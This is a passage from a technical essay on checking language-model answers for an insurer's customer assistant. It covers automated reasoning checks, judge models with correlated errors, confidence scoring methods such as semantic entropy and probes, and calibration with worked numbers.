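Later models overturned the claim about planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks, many much harder than the earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced every name with a random string. The argument for a sound checker still holds, however, because a language model can't guarantee that its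 plans are valid. The researchers therefore passed every plan through VAL, an external validation program.

These planning tasks were already in a formal language. An insurance policy is not, so someone must translate it before a solver can prove anything. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that An and colleagues built, uses language models for two translations. The first turns a policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. The second turns each question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. A solver, which is a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares them. With M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, the main results are:

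- Valid: M and P together imply C.
- Invalid: M and P together imply that C is false.
- Satisfiable: M and P leave C open.
- Impossible: P contradicts M.

For the burst-pipe draft, P is "burst pipe, house empty for 35 days" and C is "covered". If M includes the exclusion, the result is invalid and the layer withholds the draft. If the second translation drops the 35 days, the result is satisfiable, and the solver can return one scenario in which the customer is covered and one in which she isn't. If the first translation left the exclusion out of M, the result is valid even though the answer is false, because C does follow from P and the incomplete M.

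Solvers can find exceptions that language models miss. In an invented example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can afford a park ticket. She can, because the rules let her buy discounted credit, which brings the total down to $35.34. Without the credit, the discounted ticket costs $35.75 with tax. The solver found this option, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged "no" to be the correct answer.

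The translation is harder to trust. An and colleagues tested the service on an airline's refund policy, which begins by refusing refunds to anyone who did not take a flight that operated. The exceptions come later. The automatic translation turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions, so the service rejected a correct answer about a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding. After several hours of human revision, the service approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25.0%, and no wrong ones, down from two. The test had only 62 cases, and about two-thirds of them had been used in the revision. The policy itself was also unclear in places. For example, it offered refunds for delays of at least five hours without saying whether passengers who still traveled could claim one.

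*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) observes that researchers rarely scrutinize the translation from ordinary language into logic. Its system, VERIMED, translates a requirement several times and exposes ambiguity when the translations are not logically equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a logical statement back into ordinary language and then into logic again. If the two logical versions are equivalent, that is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because a model that misreads a clause the same way each time will also produce matching versions.

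The solver also can't test anything the translation has no variable for. AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service may find the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. And if the insurer uploads last year's policy, the proof will apply only to that version.

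Even a true conclusion from a correct translation into formal logic can mislead. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that people routinely infer more from a statement than it logically implies. "Clause 12 covers burst pipes in some empty houses" follows from the insurer's policy, but the customer would probably conclude that the clause covers her house.

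### The basis of Amazon's 99% figure

When it launched the service, the company advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The 99% figure was still in use in June 2026, in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. It appears to rest on a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

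soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

In their main test, the service approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But this measure counts every unapproved answer as a success, so a check that approved nothing would score 100%. The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 right answers it saw, or 14.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the advertisement. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%.

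Soundness also depends on how often the answering model is wrong. If only 1% of the insurer's answers were wrong, a check that approved everything would have a soundness of 99%. The share of approved answers that were right, which was 94.4%, is more useful to someone about to rely on an approval.

An and colleagues accept the low approval rate because they consider a wrong approval far worse than sending a case to a person. The main test used automatic translations of the policies that no person had corrected, so a carefully revised policy might do better. But the researchers acknowledge that their artificially altered answers may not resemble real language-model mistakes. The results also suggest that the solver was only partly responsible for the low miss rate. With a single translation, the service performed about as well as three language-model judgments that had to agree. Requiring three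 translations to agree cut misses from 4.8% to 1.8% but raised false alarms from 72.0% to 85.1%.

The service returns its findings without blocking anything, so the insurer would still need a rule for acting on each result. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds, so the insurer might use the service only for answers about cover.

### Judgment by a second language model

A second language model can judge the whole answer without anyone listing the rules in advance. It can also check for problems that the narrower checks don't cover, such as a true statement that misleads. Chan and colleagues recommend using language models this way to review the conclusions of logical systems. If the insurer gives the judge the question, the draft and all of clause 12, the judge may detect the exclusion. But it may also base its verdict on only the first sentence, as the answering model did, so a pass establishes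 only that another model accepted the answer.

The instructions to the judge can matter as much as the choice of model. In the comparison by An and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 6.3% of wrong answers with a strict prompt and 49.1% with a prompt from another benchmark. With the strict prompt, however, it also rejected 64.6% of right answers. With extended reasoning, it rejected only 45.0% of them but accepted slightly more wrong answers.

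How much a judge model helps also depends on its relationship to the model it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from mathematics to general knowledge. They measured the gain from judging as the accuracy of the answers the judge accepted minus the answering model's accuracy on all questions. The gain was largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model graded its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Judging helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, so the gains may not carry over to insurance questions.

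### Why stacked checks share blind spots

Several imperfect checks add up to a nearly perfect one only if they tend to miss different wrong answers. If two checks each miss 10% of wrong answers and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the second check misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. An insurer with 100 wrong answers a month would then send customers five of them instead of one. Adding checks also increases false alarms, because a right answer has to pass every check. Two independent checks that each reject 10% of right answers together reject 19%.

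Measurements of language models are closer to the 5% case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same items. If two checks that each miss 10% of errors had this correlation, together they would miss about 4.5%.

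Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effectively independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

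The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so some apparent errors may be reasonable readings. Some items may also be hard for all the judges, but Kohli estimates that this accounts for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

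Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. On the multiple-choice part of the Colombian law benchmark, Manrique and colleagues found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

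Using a judge from another company reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more matching errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Replacing both of the insurer's models with better ones could therefore reduce total errors while making the remaining ones harder for the judge to catch. Disagreement between models can warn of an error, but not of one they all make. People may also write text to get past a check, so miss rates measured on ordinary errors may underestimate how often the check misses deliberate manipulation.

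Giving the judges different evidence can help more than adding another judge. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) made true claims from a fact-checking dataset false by changing a number or a name in each. Three small models then judged the claims from memory. Among the false claims that a stronger model had correctly rejected, 15.9% of those with a changed number were accepted by all three models, 3.1 times the rate expected from independent errors. For changed names, the rate was 3.1%, which was 18 times the expected rate. When the same models received a trusted reference for each claim, no false claim was accepted by all three.

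That result is a best case, because each reference directly contradicted the altered claim. In a harder test, Zhou and Lin used a simple search program to find passages for 190 true and 190 false scientific claims. They used the passages to recheck only the claims that a majority of judges had accepted from memory. The share of false claims accepted fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. References also made the judges worse at detecting claims that contradicted themselves. A majority accepted about 1% of these from memory and 14% with a reference, perhaps because the judges focused on whether the claim matched the reference and overlooked whether it made sense.

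## Obtaining a confidence score

Some of the drafts that pass the insurer's checks will still be wrong, so the decision policy needs a score that ranks the passing drafts by how likely they are to be correct. The six common sources of this score differ mainly in what access to the language model they require and how much extra computation they use.

| Source | What the layer computes | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
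|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model's own words were | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked | Text | A few words |
| Self-verification | The probability that the model calls its answer true | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Repeated answers | How closely several answers agree in meaning | Text | Several full answers, plus comparisons |
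| Other models | How closely other models agree with the answer | Text from several models | Several full answers, plus comparisons |
| Probe | A trained prediction from internal activations | Internal activations and labeled answers | Almost none after training |

A company that runs an open model on its own computers can use all six. A company that rents a model through a commercial interface may receive little besides text. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that many interfaces withhold token probabilities, including the one for the version of GPT-3.5 they tested. Providers can change this, so the insurer would need to check its own interface. Normally, only whoever runs the model can read its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next word. Customers of the most restrictive interfaces can therefore use only stated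 confidence, repeated answers and other models.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. The mean negative log-likelihood summarizes these probabilities:

mean NLL = −(1/L) Σⱼ ln p(tⱼ)

Here L is the number of tokens and p(tⱼ) is the probability of token j. A lower mean NLL means higher confidence. Suppose the insurer's draft had only three tokens, "Yes", "clause" and "12", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean NLL is 0.34. Raising e to the power of −0.34 gives 0.71, which the layer can use as a score between 0 and 1.

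The layer could instead multiply the three probabilities, which gives 0.36 and penalizes long answers. It could also use the lowest probability, 0.5, which belongs to the clause number. An average can hide a single low-probability token in a long answer.

All these scores apply to one particular wording, so a correct answer can score low merely because it can be phrased in many ways. When Phillips and colleagues tested the mean NLL on four small models, its average AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.66 on each of three question sets. For one model on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.504, practically chance.

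Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens sometimes works better than averaging them. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod scored the options of multiple-choice questions both ways. For Qwen-7B, using the sum instead of the average raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.753 on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and from 0.593 to 0.742 on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The two methods sometimes select different options, so part of the gain may come from ranking a different set of answers.

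### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, for example as a percentage. This works with any interface and has the most evidence from recent frontier models.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for the stated confidence of many models. A useful baseline assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Its Brier score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and a model needs some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to beat it.

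| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two strong models, both from early 2026, easily beat the constant forecast. Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did much worse than it, so an application would do better to ignore Flash-Lite's percentages than to take them at face value.

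Even a strong model can give nearly every answer the same high confidence score. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. In the condition with "buried" evidence, 118 answers had a confidence of at least 90%, and 22 of them were wrong. Only five answers scored lower, and four of those were wrong. A threshold of 90% would have stopped those four errors and let the other 22 through. Refitting the scores as probabilities could correct the average, but it can't separate answers with nearly the same score. Claude's Fable 5 had more varied scores and was better calibrated, so the insurer can't assume that a result for one frontier model applies to another.

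A model can also state its confidence before it attempts a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. They removed 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates ranked the conjectures it resolved above the others with an AUROC of 0.714. The model had selected only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, which probably made the ranking harder because the set excluded those it considered hopeless.

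### The model's verdict on its own answer

In self-verification, the layer shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. It doesn't wait for a written verdict. It reads the probabilities of the two possible next words and calculates:

score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.80.

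Phalod tested five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters to see whether this second call is worth making when the first already provides token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | Science: average | Science: sum | Science: self-verification | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: sum | Misconceptions: self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
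| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, self-verification gave the best ranking for three of the five models. On the misconceptions, the summed log-probability beat self-verification for every model, without extra computation. TinyLlama's 0.363 is well below chance, so it tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Phalod tentatively suggests that self-verification may detect a slip in reasoning but not a misconception, because the same misconception affects the check. The two question sets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

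The wording of the request also matters. When Phalod rephrased it as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on the misconceptions rose from 0.548 to 0.620. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since the DeepSeek model is slightly larger than Qwen-7B but was poor at assessing its own answers.

Whether the extra call helps also depends on how strict the policy is. For Qwen-7B on the science questions, a user who could accept at most 10% error would have kept 46.3% of the answers with self-verification and 33.4% with the summed log-probability. But if the user kept 80% of the answers, the sum would have given a lower error rate (23.5% against 27.1%).

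If the interface withholds token probabilities, the layer can prompt a model to judge the answer in words. Bouchard and Chauhan convert "incorrect", "I am not sure" and "correct" into 0, 0.5 and 1. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the best judge of this kind had an AUROC of 0.51, while a score based on repeated answers reached 0.88. The models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and newer ones may be much better judges.

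### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording.

The insurer first asks the model the burst-pipe question ten times. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, high enough for the answers to differ. At a temperature of zero, the ten answers would normally be identical, so the entropy would be zero for every question.

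An entailment model then groups the answers, putting two together if each follows from the other. "Clause 12 covers this" and "The policy pays under clause 12" go in the same group. "Covered" and "covered if the house was empty for less than 30 days" go in different groups, because only one implies the other.

Suppose seven answers mean "covered", two mean "not covered" and one means "covered in summer only". The shares of the groups are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is:

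H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802

The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10 = 2.303, when they all have different meanings. Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum, 2.303, and subtracting the result from 1. Here the score is 1 − 0.802/2.303 = 0.65.

This version needs only the model's text output. If token probabilities are also available, the layer can weight each group by the probability of its answers instead of the number of answers.

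The entropy depends neither on which answer is right nor on which one the insurer plans to send. In the burst-pipe case, the right answer is the one that appeared twice, but a draft with the answer that appeared only once would score 0.65, the same as any other draft. A simpler measure, the share of samples that agree with the draft, would give that draft 0.1.

Errors in the grouping also change the score. If the entailment model wrongly split the seven "covered" answers into groups of four and three, the entropy would rise to 1.28 and the score would fall to 0.44. High entropy may also simply mean that the question was ambiguous.

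Other measures use the same samples without forming explicit groups. One, Deg, is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, and each answer is also paired with itself, Deg is 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46. Another, EigV, estimates the number of distinct meanings, which here is 3.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on questions that models answered without writing out their reasoning. Deg and EigV had the highest average rank across seven measures and four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The probability of the whole answer, which takes far less computation, came next. But a method's average rank doesn't reliably show how well it works on a given task. For the smallest Qwen model, Deg had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia, 0.55 on programming and 0.46 on arithmetic.

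The main drawback of all these methods is that they require several answers to every question. A semantic entropy probe avoids this by predicting from the model's internal activations whether the entropy would be high. In the tests by Phillips and colleagues, using the probe instead lowered the average AUROC from 0.826 to 0.745 on trivia and from 0.702 to 0.610 on medical questions.

### Disagreement between different models

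If the insurer's model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. Another model might answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use that possibility in a method developed largely at MIT. It combines two quantities:

- AU = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers
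- EU = the average similarity among its own answers − the average similarity between its answers and those of other models

The letters stand for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Here, aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in one model's answers, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether it is the right model to ask. Their sum is the total uncertainty, TU. The model's similarity to itself cancels out in the sum, which leaves:

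TU = 1 − the average similarity between the model's answers and those of other models

Suppose the insurer's model always answers "covered", so AU is 0. If one of four other models always agrees and the remaining three always answer "not covered", the average similarity is 0.25 and TU is 0.75. The insurer would now have a reason to withhold the draft.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five models, so both methods used the same number of answers. The cross-model score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on translation. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had a clearly higher EU than right ones, so comparing models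 revealed some errors that repeated answers from one model had missed.

The gain from TU was often smaller when the researchers used it to filter answers. When they withheld the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2% with TU and 66.2% with AU. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was lower with TU (73.0%) than with AU (75.0%).

They also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is still close to chance.

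The method works best when a question has one right answer that most of the models can give, because wrong answers then vary more than right ones. It works badly for summaries because two good summaries can differ. It also works less well when the models differ in which questions they can answer, since only one of them may be right. Adding a model that lacks the relevant knowledge could therefore lower the confidence scores of the insurer's right answers.

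Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that choosing models from different companies had worked better than more complex approaches. But Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often share errors, and if all five models give the same wrong answer, TU is also zero.

### A probe trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. To train one, the insurer needs a set of questions, the model's answers and a label for each answer. For every question, it records the activations at one point in the model as a list of numbers, h. It then fits the weights w and the constant b in:

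probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

After training, the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the list. Phillips and colleagues read the activations just before the model writes its first word, so a decision layer could stop the model from generating an answer that is likely to be wrong. However, the insurer needs access to the activations and must label answers to train the probe.

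Phillips and colleagues compared this kind of probe with semantic entropy on four models and three question sets: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions (MedicalQA). Each set had 1,000 questions, with 700 for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. A language model judged which answers were right. They also used a second small classifier to combine the two scores. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

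| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Trivia | Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Trivia | Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Trivia | Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| Biomedical | Qwen3 4B | 40.4% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
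| Biomedical | Gemma 3 4B | 36.4% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| Biomedical | Ministral 8B | 50.3% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| Medical exam | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Medical exam | Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Medical exam | Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Medical exam | Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

A probe was most clearly useful with Qwen on trivia, where many right and wrong answers had the same near-zero semantic entropy. The probe gave these answers different scores, and its risk estimates were often higher for the wrong ones. Combining the probe with semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910.

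This gain was not typical. The combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only five of the 12 rows. Averaged over the four models, it was better on trivia and slightly worse on the other two sets. It had a higher AUROC than the probe alone in every row. Phillips and colleagues write that the combination consistently improved AUROC over entropy-based scores, but that holds only for the average results with the scores they tested that need less computation, such as the mean NLL.

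One possible reason is that the researchers trained the combination on the same 700 questions they had used to fit the probe. A probe looks more accurate on those questions than it is on new ones, so the combination may give the probe too much weight. The researchers acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. With about 150 test questions per row, many of the differences could also be due to chance.

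AUROC is an incomplete measure here too. For Ministral on biomedical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but it improved the risk-coverage curve and let the system reach error rates that entropy alone could not. The combination had a better area under that curve than semantic entropy in seven of the 12 rows. An insurer with a strict error limit might therefore choose the combination even though it ranks the answers slightly worse overall.

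Bouchard and Chauhan combined confidence scores in a weighted average, using graded answers to choose the weights. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the combined score had the best or second-best AUROC on four of six benchmarks. The ranking of the individual scores changed from one benchmark to the next, so an insurer can't rely on weights chosen for someone else's application.

### Consistency and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest objection to these methods. They argue that most of them measure only whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups, and measures such as EigV do so less explicitly. They say the same of self-verification, which tests whether an answer fits what the model has already learned. None of these methods compares the answer with anything outside the model. If the insurer's model has learned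 the wrong rule about empty houses, it can repeat the error ten times, approve it on review and get a high confidence score.

The paper also reports that the methods disagree about which answers are doubtful. The comparison used the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B on one benchmark. The overlap between semantic entropy and self-verification was 0.08, measured as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list had 100 questions, they would share about 15, whereas two random lists would share about 10.

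Chen and colleagues argue that the high AUROCs of these methods don't show that consistency is a good enough guide to truth, because easy cases dominate such averages, while the most harmful errors are the confident ones. The zero-entropy errors that Phillips and colleagues found with Qwen support this argument. Semantic entropy also has the same value whichever group of answers is right, so it can be low when the model is wrong.

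But the objection doesn't show that consistency is a poor signal overall. Chen and colleagues exempt probes from their criticism and recommend them because a probe learns from answers labeled as right or wrong. In the comparisons by Phillips and colleagues, however, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in eight of the 12 rows and the probe in only three, which suggests that learning from labels isn't decisive.

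A second study suggests that consistency captures most of what the activations reveal. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, trained classifiers on increasingly detailed information from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For a Qwen model answering trivia questions, a classifier that received only the meanings of the answers had an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding internal activations raised it to 0.908. For the other two models, both additions together raised the AUROC by less than 0.02. For the Qwen model, activations helped most with confident errors, the cases where Chen and colleagues expect consistency to fail.

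The case against self-verification is weaker. Chen and colleagues support it with a plot in which answers with high and low self-verification scores occupy different regions of the model's internal activations. The model computes the score from those activations, so some separation is almost inevitable, and the separation doesn't show whether the score tracks correctness. Phalod's AUROC of 0.886 for Qwen-7B on science questions shows that it sometimes does. The results on misconceptions fit the objection better.

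Chen and colleagues also exempt comparisons between separately trained models. These comparisons still measure agreement, so they help only where the second model makes different errors. Hamidieh and colleagues measured gains from such comparisons, which shows that the errors sometimes do differ.

It is unclear how these results carry over to frontier models. The tests of probes used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the cross-model tests were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues expect larger models to make more coherent errors, which would make repeated answers less informative. Ou and colleagues found lower uncertainty scores in larger models, but they compared models only up to 4 billion parameters, and lower scores are appropriate if the larger model is right more often.

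Chen and colleagues propose testing a score on the errors that matter most by letting it reject very few right answers, such as fewer than one in 1,000, and counting how many wrong ones it catches. The insurer's assistant gives 900 right answers a month, so rejecting even one of them would exceed that limit. They also suggest calculating AUROC only among the most confident answers, which is more practical. Even then, the top band contains six wrong answers a month, so the insurer would need many months of labeled cases to tell two good scores apart.

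## Turning a score into a usable probability

The insurer's threshold of 0.90 applies to the probability that a draft is right. The ten burst-pipe answers gave a semantic-entropy score of 0.65, which doesn't mean the draft had a 65% chance of being right. Before comparing the score with the threshold, the insurer has to find out how often drafts that score 0.65 are right.

### Collecting and splitting labeled cases

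The insurer starts with drafts that answer real customer questions, and its advisers label each one right or wrong. The drafts should come from the same model and prompt as those the layer will score in use, and cover the same mix of topics. They should include only drafts that passed the validation checks, because the layer won't score any others. If the insurer used only drafts that led to complaints, the fitted probabilities would be too low.

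It then splits the cases at random, using one part to fit a map from score to probability and another to test it. A score that needs training, such as a probe's, requires a third part. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, used 52.5% of their cases to train a score, 17.5% to fit the map and 30% to test it. Testing on the cases used for fitting can be worthless, because the simplest map replaces each score with the share of right answers among the cases that have it, so its calibration error on those cases is always zero.

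### Fitting the map

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 labeled drafts for fitting, and only four different raw scores occur among them.

| Raw score | Drafts | Right | Probability from binning | Probability from Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 600 | 594 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.86 | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.42 | 100 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Binning groups drafts with similar scores and uses each group's observed share of right answers as its probability. It makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between score and accuracy, but every bin needs enough cases. With 80 right answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 71% to 87%. With 16 out of 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide for the insurer to tell whether the bin belongs above or below its threshold.

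Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting map from scores to probabilities that never falls as the score rises. If two equal-sized groups of drafts scored 0.60 and 0.70, and 70% of the first group but only 60% of the second were right, it would merge the groups and give both a probability of 65%. In the table, the share of correct drafts already rises with the score, so the result is the same as for binning. Isotonic regression determines the groups from the data, but it estimates each group's probability from the cases in that group, so it also needs a lot of data.

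Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

For the insurer's data, the best fit is a = 8.57 and b = −4.19. A score of 0.65 gives 8.57 × 0.65 − 4.19 = 1.38, so the estimated probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1.38) = 0.80. Platt scaling needs far fewer cases than binning because every case helps to estimate the same two numbers. However, the true relationship between score and probability may not follow the curve that Platt scaling assumes.

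Temperature scaling converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides them by a temperature T, the only adjustable number, and converts the result back. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Sun and colleagues used this method and found that the calibration set, which needed at least 40 cases, was the tightest limit on reducing the amount of labeled data.

The refit doesn't change any answers, but it changes what the insurer does with them. With a threshold of 0.90, the 200 drafts with a raw score of 0.86 would all go to advisers. Once the insurer knows that 95% of them are right, it can send them. Each is then worth £6.50 on average instead of £3, a gain of £700 in total.

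### Measuring calibration on fresh cases

As a formula, the expected calibration error (ECE) is:

ECE = Σ (share of drafts in the bin) × |share right − average score|

The Brier score averages (score − outcome)² over individual drafts. Suppose the 1,000 fresh test drafts happen to have the same counts as the fitting set. The raw scores then give:

| Raw score | Share of drafts | Share right | Gap | Average squared error |
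|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.183 |
| 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.234 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.045 (ECE) | 0.059 (Brier score) |

Among the drafts scored 0.65, for example, the squared error is 0.35² for the 80% that are right and 0.65² for the 20% that are wrong, an average of 0.183. After binning, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.054. The Brier score can't reach zero because some drafts with the same score are right and others are wrong.

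The ECE also depends on the bins, unlike the Brier score, which needs none. The raw scores have an ECE of 0.045 with ten bins of equal width, 0.033 with two and 0.021 with one, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. Bins with very few cases inflate the ECE through chance. If each bin holds ten drafts that all have a 90% chance of being right, the share that are right will miss 90% by about 7 percentage points on average. Comparing two ECEs therefore means little unless they come from the same bins and similar numbers of cases.

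### Good averages and poor calibration on one topic

Suppose 190 of the 200 drafts with a refitted score of 0.95 are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. But 20 of the drafts concern empty houses, and only 14 of those are right. The insurer loses an average of £11 on each answer it sends about an empty house.

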